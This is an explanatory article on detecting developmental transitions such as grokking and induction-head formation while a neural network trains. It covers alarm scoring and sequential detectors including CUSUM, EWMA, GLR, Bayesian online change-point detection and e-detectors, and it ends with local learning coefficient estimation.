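# Online change-point detection of developmental transitions during neural network training

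## What it means to detect a training transition while the run is in progress

Online change-point detection of developmental transitions means trying to detect, while a neural network is still training, that its internal structure or behaviour has begun to change quickly. Change-point detection is an older branch of statistics concerned with finding when a sequence of measurements starts to follow a different pattern, but it has only recently been applied to training runs. Researchers found most of the transitions known today by examining saved copies of a network after training had ended. Only a few studies, mostly small and recent preprints, have examined whether the transitions could have been detected in time.

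### Training runs and their records

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Researchers measure the length of a run in steps, epochs (passes through the whole training set) or, for language models, tokens.

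A falling loss on the training examples may only mean that the network has memorized them, so researchers also compute the loss on examples they never train on. This is called the held-out, test, or validation loss. The training program also saves checkpoints at intervals, each a copy of the weights at one step. Researchers can run new measurements on a checkpoint later, but they can recover the weights between checkpoints only by repeating that stretch of the run.

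A developmental transition is a comparatively rapid change in the network's internal structure or behaviour during training. A stage is the period between two boundaries, during which one kind of change dominates. Much of the work on the subject uses grokking and the formation of induction heads as test cases.

### Grokking

Grokking is generalization that arrives abruptly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in the blanks of a table for an operation such as division modulo 97, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table and reached close to perfect accuracy on that half before step 1,000. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out half until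 about step 100,000, and accuracy there took close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss got worse for most of the wait. Such a long delay is typical when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, held-out accuracy follows training accuracy more closely.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens during the wait before held-out loss drops, using a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation, using five frequencies. The team tracked this mechanism through training with a "restricted loss", which is the network's loss after all but these five frequencies are removed from its outputs. The network memorized its training data in the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400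 it built the rotation mechanism while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat. The held-out loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network removed its memorized solution. The network had therefore built most of the mechanism before the visible drop, which is why people hope for an early warning.

### Induction heads and the heads that precede them

An attention head is a transformer component that, at each position in a text, draws information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and the text now reads "Ada", the head draws information from the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

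It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Lovelace" then contains information about "Ada", and the induction head can find that position by searching for a match with the current token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed this circuit through the training of 34 transformers. Induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same window. The team measured that ability as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The gap was under 0.15 nats before the window (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and about 0.4 afterwards. The loss curve showed a small bump during this window.

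Ordinary one-layer models never went through the change, because the circuit needs a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that previous-token heads formed in one stage of a small language model's training and induction heads in the next, so the appearance of the first could serve as a warning of the second.

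### Locating, detecting and forecasting

Retrospective detection locates a transition using the whole training record, including what came after the transition. Online detection determines at each step whether a transition has begun, using only the record up to that step. A forecast, made before the transition is complete, predicts when it will be complete. Locating a transition afterwards is weak evidence that it could have been detected as it happened or forecast.

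Hoogland and colleagues found their stages by estimating the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, at many checkpoints. They smoothed the finished curve and put boundaries where it levelled off. During a run, the later checkpoints aren't available yet, and a curve that is levelling off can look exactly like a curve with a little noise in it.

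A metric for tracking a transition may depend on information available only after training. Restricted loss tracks very well how grokking unfolds, but computing it requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the trained network. They wrote that they had no general criterion for predicting when the transition would happen.

Selection is also a problem. Researchers who study only finished runs chosen because they contain a transition already know there is something to find, so they cannot count false alarms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective in this way. They call for prospective tests before anyone relies on such signals.

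In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image networks on synthetic pictures with known generating factors. The experimenter could therefore measure how much information about those factors was still readable from the network's features, which a monitor without labels could not do. In nine of ten runs, the readability fell abruptly and stayed down while the loss kept falling. Standard change-point detection on signals that need no labels rarely flagged the decline near its onset.

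Detecting a transition is also different from forecasting it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed and compared two rules for predicting when each would acquire induction. One rule triggered when the training loss crossed a threshold, and the other when the previous-token head appeared. Both rules ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the loss rule typically gave 50 steps of notice, while the previous-token rule gave 975, a difference that the correlation alone would not have revealed. Howe calls the loss rule a nowcast, meaning that it registers the change as it happens.

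### Scoring an alarm

The comparison needs a few terms with fixed meanings.

- The onset is the time at which a transition begins, under a stated definition.
- The event is the first time the run meets a stated criterion for the completed transition.
- The alarm is the time at which the detector reports a transition.
- The detection delay is the time from onset to alarm.
- The lead is the time from alarm to event, positive when the alarm comes first.
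- A negative run is a training run in which the transition of interest never occurs. An alarm in such a run is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs with an alarm.

In a hypothetical run, the onset is at step 4,000, the alarm at step 4,600 and the event at step 5,500. The alarm comes 600 steps after the onset (its delay) and 900 steps before the event (its lead). A paper that reports only one of these numbers can make the same detector look slow or predictive. Delay and lead add up to 1,500 steps, the full length of the transition, so a detector that reacts to this transition can't have a lead longer than that. A longer lead requires an earlier sign, such as a precursor that forms before the transition starts.

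The lead also depends on how often the program takes measurements. If it computes the monitored quantity only every 1,000 steps, the reading at step 4,000 shows no change yet, so the alarm can come at step 5,000 at the earliest and the lead shrinks to 500 steps. If it takes a reading every 2,000 steps, the alarm comes at step 6,000, after the event.

How an alarm is scored depends on where one places the onset and the event. Suppose a detector had alarmed at epoch 5,000 of the modular-addition run. If the onset is the start of circuit formation, at epoch 1,400, the alarm was 3,600 epochs late. If the onset is the start of the drop in held-out loss, at epoch 9,400, the alarm came 4,400 epochs before the onset, and a strict scorer would count it as premature. Howe first tried placing the event at half of a run's own maximum performance, but this definition failed because of a late outlier,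 and a run's maximum is unknown until the run is over. Howe's later experiments use a fixed criterion, which is an advantage of at least 2 nats at copying repeated text at two evaluations in a row.

Lead alone is not enough to judge a detector, because a rule that alarms at step 1 of every run misses nothing and has the longest possible lead. Its false alarms show up only in negative runs, where no transition occurs. For a stream of measurements in which nothing changes, statisticians use the average run length, the mean number of observations before a detector alarms. Good negative runs are hard to obtain. In experiments by Power and colleagues, networks never generalized on some operations within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Such a run may be a true negative or may have stopped too soon. Howe avoided this ambiguity by building runs in which induction could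 not arise, either because the training text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer.

### What a timely alarm would allow

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a post that set out a research programme on how structure forms during training, makes the practical case for detecting transitions. If evaluators knew when a structural change happens, they would know when and where to look, and in the best case developers could intervene or abort the run. In a comment on the post, John Wentworth argued more strongly for focusing on transitions, because a network changes slowly between them, giving an observer plenty of notice and a basis for extrapolation that fails at the transition itself.

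The least demanding response to an alarm is to save more checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for their small models, one every 50 steps. They had only about 15 for the larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, with each checkpoint at twice the step count of the one before. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it holds about one of these checkpoints. They listed this low resolution as a weakness of their evidence. An alarm near the start of the window would have let them save more checkpoints within it.

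An alarm could also trigger a targeted evaluation that takes too much compute to run at every checkpoint. The most demanding use is pausing the run before the new behaviour is established, which requires a lead longer than the time people need to respond. If each step of the invented run takes ten seconds, a lead of 900 steps is two and a half hours. After a late alarm, a developer can still go back to an earlier checkpoint but loses the training done since. Barez and colleagues describe a full cycle in which developers set the acceptable range of a monitored quantity in advance, intervene when the quantity leaves that range, and then test the network again. They report that no published system runs the whole cycle at scale.

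All these uses are easier when the alarm identifies what changed. A jump in the loss shows only that something changed, and the cause may be the experimenters' own schedule. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a training setting, at step 4,750 of their small runs, and every loss curve shows a slight deviation there that is unrelated to induction heads. One of their models also had a loss spike that they could not explain. A detector on the loss might raise an alarm at any of these, and finding out what had happened would use up some of the lead time. The 2023 post by Hoogland and colleagues lists, among the ways their programme could fail, the possibility that changes of some sort go on almost constantly in some part of the weights. In that case, alarms that show only that something changed would be close to useless.

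A score for how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is much more informative, since a rise in it suggests that induction heads are forming and indicates a specific test to run. But choosing such a score requires already knowing what to measure, which rules out transitions nobody has studied. Even a correctly identified change can still lead to a wrong forecast. Howe constructed an artificial language in which attention to the previous token is useful by itself, and trained ten models on it under conditions that blocked induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten, and the rule that had worked well before raised a false alarm every time.

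## How sequential change-point detectors work and how fast they can be

A sequential change-point detector takes one measurement at a time and, after each one, either raises an alarm or waits for the next. Statisticians have worked on such detectors since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart designed control charts for monitoring factory output. Their theory gives an estimate of the shortest possible detection delay, which depends on the size of the change relative to the noise and on how rare the user wants false alarms to be.

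### The standard problem

In the standard problem, readings x₁, x₂, x₃, … arrive in order. Before some unknown time, they are independent draws from a probability distribution with density f₀, and from that time on, they are independent draws from another with density f₁. The change may never happen. In a training run, the readings might be an attention score computed at each checkpoint, with f₀ describing its distribution before induction heads form and f₁ its distribution afterwards. Real training metrics fit this description poorly because they drift and neighbouring readings are correlated, but the standard problem still shows how well a detector can do under good conditions.

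The user wants a long average run length (ARL) and a short delay, but these goals conflict. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using simulated noise with standard deviation 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at reading 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot. A detector with an alarm threshold of 2 caught it after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have reacted sooner but produced a false alarm at reading 112.

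### CUSUM

The simplest rule, a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading is extreme enough. It works well for large jumps but ignores all earlier readings, so it is slow to find a small shift that shows only when many readings are combined. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a rule that combines them.

1. Score each reading by its log-likelihood ratio, ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. The score is positive if the reading is more probable under the post-change distribution and negative if it is less probable. On average it is negative before the change and positive after it.
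2. Suppose the change happened at reading k. The evidence for this, compared with no change at all, is the sum ℓ(x_k) + … + ℓ(x_n). Readings before k have the same probability either way, so they cancel out.
3. Since k is unknown, take the largest of these sums over all possible k. Include the empty sum, which is zero and stands for "no change yet". Call the result W_n.
4. When a new reading arrives, every candidate sum grows by the same amount, ℓ(x_n). The best candidate therefore stays the best unless its total falls below zero, in which case the empty sum replaces it.

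The fourth step gives the recursion

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), with W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm the first time W_n reaches a threshold b. It has to store only one number, however long the run. W_n also equals the running total of all the scores minus the lowest value that total has reached, so CUSUM in effect detects when a falling total has started to rise.

Suppose the readings have a Gaussian distribution, and the change raises their mean by d standard deviations without altering their spread. If z is the number of standard deviations a reading lies above the old mean, the score simplifies to ℓ = d·z − d²/2, which is z − 0.5 when d = 1. The table shows CUSUM applied to nine invented readings, with the change at the fifth.

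| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Score, z − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm at reading 9, the fifth from the new distribution. No single reading would have justified the alarm, since even the largest, 1.9, is not unusual in a long series. In this example, the last zero in the bottom row also correctly estimates the onset of the change, just after reading 4.

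CUSUM as derived requires knowing both the distribution before the change, f₀, and the distribution after it, f₁. If the readings are independent and f₀ is right, a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length to false alarm of at least γ. This guarantee holds even if f₁ is wrong, but a wrong f₁ makes the detector slower to react to the true change.

### The shortest possible delay

How fast W climbs after a change depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

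D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx.

D is the average score, in nats, of a reading taken after the change. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the threshold is ln γ, W takes about ln γ / D readings to reach it.

To show that no other rule could do better, Gary Lorden needed a definition of delay that didn't depend on when the change happens. His 1971 criterion is the largest average delay over all possible change times and all possible histories of readings before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives while W is at zero, so all the evidence has yet to accumulate.

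Lorden proved that as the required average run length γ grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay smaller than ln γ / D to first order, and that CUSUM attains this bound. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. George Moustakides strengthened it in 1986 by showing that for independent readings with known distributions, CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay at any given average run length. Ritov gave another proof in 1990, according to *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008). Under these conditions, no other rule can improve on CUSUM by this criterion, so a faster alarm requires a more informative metric, more frequent readings or more false alarms.

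In the Gaussian case, z averages d after the change, so d·z − d²/2 averages d² − d²/2. So D = d²/2, and the delay is about 2 ln(ARL)/d². For an average run length (ARL) of 1,000, ln(ARL) is about 6.9, which gives the delays below. The last column converts them to training steps for a program that computes the metric every 500 steps.

| Shift in standard deviations (d) | Nats per reading (D) | Delay in readings | Delay in training steps |
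|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 27,600 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1,700 |

These figures are approximations because the formula keeps only the part of the delay that dominates when the average run length is very large, and at 1,000 the rest still matters. A CUSUM with its threshold at ln 1,000 has an average run length above 1,000, so a user who needs only 1,000 can lower the threshold and detect changes somewhat sooner. Treating W as a continuous random walk gives a more accurate approximation, (ln(ARL × D) − 1)/D, which yields about 31 readings for a shift of half a standard deviation, 10 for one and 3.3 for two. The true delay for the half-standard-deviation shift is therefore closer to 15,000 steps than 27,600, but that is still longer than many small experiments.

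In the invented run from the first section, the onset is at step 4,000 and the event is at step 5,500. With a reading every 500 steps, and no visible change at step 4,000 itself, only the readings at 4,500, 5,000 and 5,500 can contribute to an alarm by the time of the event. Detecting a shift of two standard deviations takes slightly more than three readings on average, so the alarm would typically come at about the time of the event or after it. For an alarm at step 5,000, 500 steps before the event, two readings would have to supply all 6.9 nats, which by the first-order formula requires a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations.

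Someone designing a monitor can shorten the delay much more by finding a less noisy metric than by accepting more false alarms. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of d but grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Halving the noise in a metric doubles d and cuts the delay to a quarter. Lowering the average run length from 1,000 to 100, which allows ten times as many false alarms, cuts the delay by only a third.

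Reading the metric more often also helps. At one reading every 50 steps, the spacing Olsson and colleagues used for their small models, 14 readings take only 700 steps. But this gain requires the noise in neighbouring readings to be independent, because ten consecutive readings that share the same noise provide little more information than one.

The formula also assumes that the metric jumps to its new level at once. If it climbs gradually, the first readings after the onset provide little evidence. A metric that rises by half a standard deviation per reading provides 0.125 nats at the first reading and 0.5 at the second. Accumulating 6.9 nats takes five readings, even if the user knows the shape of the climb in advance.

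### When the size of the change is unknown

Nobody knows in advance exactly how far a metric will move. If a user designs CUSUM for a shift of d and the true shift is s, both in standard deviations, the average score after the change is d·s − d²/2, and the delay is roughly the threshold divided by this average. With d = 1 and a threshold of 6.9, detecting a true shift of 2 takes 4.6 readings instead of the best possible 3.5, and detecting a shift of 0.6 takes 69 instead of 38. At a true shift of 0.5, the average score is zero, and W can reach the threshold only through runs of noise. A CUSUM tuned for large changes may miss small ones almost completely, so it is safer to design for the smallest change worth catching.

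Error in the score can add much more delay than this when readings have many dimensions. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to detecting the point in a text where a language model starts to make things up. With 33 features measured per token and an average run length of 100, the formula gave a shortest delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a neural network with a learned score, took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets it caught, and no detector caught as many as a third of the onsets. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which captured less than a quarter of the divergence he estimated the features to contain. The formula gives the delay achievable with the best score, but not a way to find that score.

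Several other detectors need less advance knowledge than CUSUM.

**The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA)** smooths the readings and raises an alarm when the smoothed value strays too far from normal. The smoothed value is Z_n = a·x_n + (1 − a)·Z_{n−1}, where x_n is the latest reading and a is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen by the user. A small weight averages over many readings, which helps detect small shifts but delays the response to large ones. For independent readings, the variance of Z settles at a/(2 − a) times that of a single reading. With a = 0.2, this factor is one ninth, so the standard deviation of Z is a third of that of a single reading. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor in a detector for many variables at once.

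Suppose the limit is three standard deviations of Z, which equals one standard deviation of the raw readings. Ignoring noise, Z crosses the limit at the fourth reading after a shift of two raw standard deviations. After a shift of one, Z only approaches the limit, so crossing it depends on noise. The recursion does not require knowing what the change will look like, but setting the limit requires the mean and spread of the readings before the change. The method guarantees nothing about false alarms, so the user has to work out the average run length for a given weight and limit, by calculation or simulation. The accuracy of that result depends on how well the assumed model describes normal readings.

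**The Page–Hinkley test** replaces the old mean, which CUSUM needs in advance, with the running mean of all readings so far. It subtracts this mean and a small tolerance from each reading and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold. CUSUM makes the same comparison, so if the true old mean is used instead of the running mean and the tolerance is half the expected shift, the test is exactly the Gaussian CUSUM in different units.

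The running mean makes the test convenient, but it also absorbs part of the change. If the shift comes after 20 readings, the running mean has moved a third of the way to the new level 10 readings later, and each further reading adds less evidence of a change. The user still has to choose the direction of the change, the tolerance and the threshold. The test has no general guarantee on false alarms, because the CUSUM guarantee assumes a known old distribution. A metric that rises slowly throughout training will eventually set off the test without any transition if it stays far enough above its running mean.

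**The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR)** handles changes of unknown size. For each candidate change time, it finds the change size that best fits the later readings and computes the evidence for that size. It then takes the largest value over all candidates. In the Gaussian case with a known old mean, m readings with an average z of z̄ since the candidate time give m·z̄²/2 nats. Eight readings averaging 1.5 give 9 nats, and so do two readings averaging 3. The same detector can thus respond quickly to a large jump and still accumulate evidence for a small one. Because GLR picks the best-fitting change, it finds more apparent evidence in noise than CUSUM does, so it needs a higher threshold for the same average run length.

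GLR has no simple recursion like CUSUM's, so a direct implementation has to re-examine every earlier reading as a candidate change time whenever a new one arrives. One remedy is to look back only over a fixed window. But as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors*, the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

The FOCuS algorithm computes the exact statistic without a window. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes software for it and explains the geometry behind it. Each candidate is a point on a plot of the running total of the readings against the reading number. If a rubber band were stretched around the points, only those at its corners could be the best candidate for any size of change. A point inside the band can never become the best candidate later, so the program discards it permanently. The number of remaining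 candidates grows only logarithmically with the number of readings.

This saving matters for a quantity such as the loss, which the training program produces at every step. After a million steps, FOCuS checks tens of candidates instead of a million. The saving hardly matters for a metric computed at a few hundred checkpoints, since a computer can check a few hundred candidates in an instant.

GLR requires the user to specify a family of distributions and, in the basic Gaussian version, the noise level. The user can supply the old mean or estimate it along with the new one. As with EWMA, users usually set the threshold by simulating readings that contain no change. Shin and colleagues note that the theory for GLR mostly covers very long average run lengths, so at a particular value such as 1,000 it gives an approximation rather than a guarantee.

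### Bayesian online change-point detection

The methods so far reduce the evidence to one number and compare it with a threshold. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability distribution over how long ago the last change happened. They call this time the run length, which grows by one with each reading and returns to zero at a change. It is unrelated to a detector's average run length. Fearnhead and Liu developed the same calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

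The user supplies a model of the readings between changes and a hazard rate. The model includes a prior distribution over its parameters, which specifies, for example, the range in which the mean is likely to lie. The hazard rate is the probability that a change occurs at any given step. A constant hazard of 1/λ means that changes come every λ readings on average. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm updates its distribution as follows.

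1. For each possible run length, it computes how probable the new reading is, given only the readings that belong to that run.
2. It multiplies the old probability of each run length by this value and by 1 minus the hazard. The result is the weight for a run that continues and is now one reading longer.
3. It multiplies the same products by the hazard instead and adds them all up. This is the weight for a change, which sets the run length to zero.
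4. It divides all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.

The list of possible run lengths grows by one with every reading. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones once their combined probability is below a small value such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per reading constant. They tested the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, with λ set at 250. The most probable run length dropped to near zero where the mean of the measurements changed abruptly. These changes correspond to boundaries between rock layers.

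The algorithm produces a distribution over run lengths, so the user has to add a rule for raising an alarm. A workable rule is to alarm when the total probability of all run lengths below, say, five exceeds 0.9. Alarming when a run length of exactly zero becomes probable can't work with a constant hazard. Steps 2 and 3 split the same products in the fixed proportion 1 − 1/λ to 1/λ, so the probability of a run length of zero is always 1/λ, whatever the reading. A change becomes visible only over the next few readings, as those that fit a new level shift probability towards short runs.

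The hazard rate affects the delay much as the threshold does in CUSUM. With a hazard of 1/100, the initial odds against a change at any given step are 99 to 1, so the readings that follow must supply ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to make the odds even. A user who expects one transition in a run of 100 checkpoints might choose this value. One who expects fewer will choose a lower hazard, and the alarm will come later.

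Bayesian detection offers a different kind of false-alarm guarantee. In 1963, Albert Shiryaev studied a rule for detecting a single change that raises an alarm once the probability that the change has already happened reaches 1 − α. If the model and the prior are right, the probability that the alarm is premature is at most α. This bound is an average over runs whose change times follow the prior, and under a constant hazard every run eventually changes, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate in runs that never change. Adams and MacKay state no average run length or false-alarm bound for their algorithm, so anyone who uses it as an alarm on training runs has to measure the false-alarm rate directly.

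### E-detectors

All the guarantees so far depend on a model of the readings before the change, and most require the readings to be independent. E-detectors, introduced by Shin and colleagues, need much weaker assumptions. They build on an idea that *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes in terms of gambling. A bettor bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds set so that no strategy can be expected to make money if the claim is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the claim, and the larger they are, the stronger the evidence.

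To detect a change at an unknown time, the bettor adds one new dollar before every reading and keeps betting with everything won so far. Let M be the bettor's total money. If nothing has changed, then whenever the bettor chooses to stop, the expected value of M is at most the expected number of readings. Any quantity with this property is an e-detector.

If the alarm sounds when M first reaches b, then M is at least b at the alarm. Since the expected value of M can't exceed the expected number of readings, the average run length before a false alarm must be at least b. For example, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000, without simulation or approximation.

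A bet can be fair even when the full distribution of the readings is unknown. For example, a hypothetical attention score might always lie between 0 and 1 and, before induction heads form, have an expected next value of at most 0.1, whatever the earlier scores were. Each score x multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + 2(x − 0.1). As long as the assumption holds, this factor is at most 1 on average, whatever the shape of the noise.

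If the score stays at 0.05, the factor is 0.9, and M settles near 9 as new dollars replace the losses. If the score then jumps to 0.6, the factor becomes 2, and M rises to 20, 42, 86, 174, 350, 702 and then 1,406, which triggers the alarm at the seventh reading. With one reading every 500 steps, the delay is 3,500 steps.

The user has to set a limit on normal behaviour (here, the 0.1 and the range from 0 to 1) and choose how much to bet. A larger bet reacts faster to a large change but loses more on small ones. The user can spread the money over several bet sizes and keep the guarantee, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. If f₀ and f₁ are known, the best bet multiplies the money by f₁(x)/f₀(x). This gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical relative of CUSUM that adds up the evidence for all candidate change times, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest.

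Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They defined the normal state as an average score difference of −1 or lower, and an improvement as an average above +1. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. A parametric method would have needed a model of basketball scores, whose mean and variance change from season to season.

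The guarantee depends on the stated limit. If the expected attention score rises slowly from 0.05 to 0.15 for reasons unrelated to induction heads, the bets become profitable and the detector will eventually raise an alarm. Even without the independence assumption, setting the limit therefore requires knowing how the metric behaves in an uneventful run.

### False alarms within a single run

A detector with an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 readings will raise a false alarm in about one in ten uneventful runs of 100 checkpoints. This happens even though the mean wait for a false alarm is ten times the length of the run, because waiting times vary widely around their mean. Xie and colleagues note that for detectors such as CUSUM with a high threshold, the wait is approximately exponential, so a false alarm is about equally likely at every reading. The chance of at least one within n readings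 is then 1 − e^(−n/ARL), which for 100 readings and an ARL of 1,000 is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

The term "false-alarm rate" can mean two different things. Many statisticians use it for 1 divided by the average run length, which is 0.1% per reading here. It can also mean the share of negative runs with an alarm, which is about 10% for the same detector. Itkin found the same gap in texts of about 120 tokens, where keeping false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate of roughly 0.01% per token.

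The exponential approximation doesn't hold for every detector, and the average run length alone doesn't limit early false alarms. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately bad rule that alarms at the first reading half the time and otherwise at a fixed later one. If the later reading is number 1,999, the average run length is 1,000, yet half of all uneventful runs have a false alarm at the first reading.

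A chart that is extra sensitive at the start is a less artificial rule with the same flaw. In one of Ramdas's examples, with an average run length of 100 and a shift of one standard deviation, such a chart catches a change at the first reading 39% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary Shewhart chart. But its chance of a false alarm at that reading is 10% instead of 1%, and its worst-case delay is 11.5 readings instead of 10.8.

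E-detectors rule out such front-loading. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b, where b is the threshold. For 100 checkpoints and a threshold of 1,000, the chance is at most 10%, which is close to the exponential estimate but doesn't rely on it. Conversely, he proves that any alarm rule is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold if it satisfies a slightly stronger version of this bound, which also covers monitoring periods whose length depends on the data.

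Lowering the chance of a false alarm over 100 checkpoints to 1% requires an average run length of about 10,000. By the first-order formula, this increases the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 14 readings to 18 (6,900 steps to 9,200). The added delay is moderate, but it grows with the number of metrics monitored. With ten unrelated metrics, each with an average run length of 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in an uneventful run of 100 checkpoints is 63%. Bringing this back to about 10% requires an average run length of roughly 10,000 for each metric.

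If the length of the run is known, one can set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate over the whole run, instead of a chosen average run length. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, do this for smartphone data from young people with unstable moods, where too many false alarms would wear out the clinicians who respond to them. They simulated 1,000 series without a change, recorded the most extreme value of the detector's statistic in each, and set the threshold so that only the desired share of series would cross it. In further simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to its target.

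Two simpler approaches did worse. Testing each day at the usual 5% level produced too many false alarms, especially over a 14-day window. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the days, was too strict and missed more real changes. This is because it does not account for how similar the results of neighbouring days are. The simulation approach works only if the simulated series behave like real uneventful ones. For a training metric, negative runs like the ones Howe built could supply such series.

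## How developmental stages are found in finished runs

To find stages in a finished run, researchers usually compute some quantity at many checkpoints and divide the resulting curve into segments. The loss takes the least compute, but it stayed flat while the rotation mechanism formed in the network Nanda and colleagues studied. Much recent work therefore uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the shape of the loss around the current weights. Computing it doesn't require knowing what the network is learning.

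### The local learning coefficient

The loss landscape gives the loss at every possible setting of the weights. Near a low point w*, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others leave it unchanged. The more changes leave it unchanged, the more degenerate the landscape is at w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures degeneracy by the volume of nearby weight settings with low loss.

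Take a small ball around w* that contains no point with a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above its value at w*. As the tolerance ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1, which leaves V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly as good as w*.

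Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two loss landscapes, each with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero along both axes, and λ = 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first region 10,000-fold but the second only tenfold. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when an already small tolerance is halved.

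When each weight adds a separate term to the loss, the LLC works like a count of the weights in use. A weight with a quadratic term (w²) contributes 1/2, one with a quartic term (w⁴) contributes 1/4, and one that has no effect contributes nothing. A model with d weights and no degeneracy therefore has an LLC of d/2. In a neural network, the LLC can be far below d/2, and it depends on the data as well as the number of weights.

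*Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the definition leaves the size of the ball to the user, and that the most degenerate point in a region determines the coefficient of the whole region. Two equally good solutions inside the same ball would therefore both get the coefficient of the more degenerate one.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in a space of several million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

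λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss on them. The average is over settings w drawn with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

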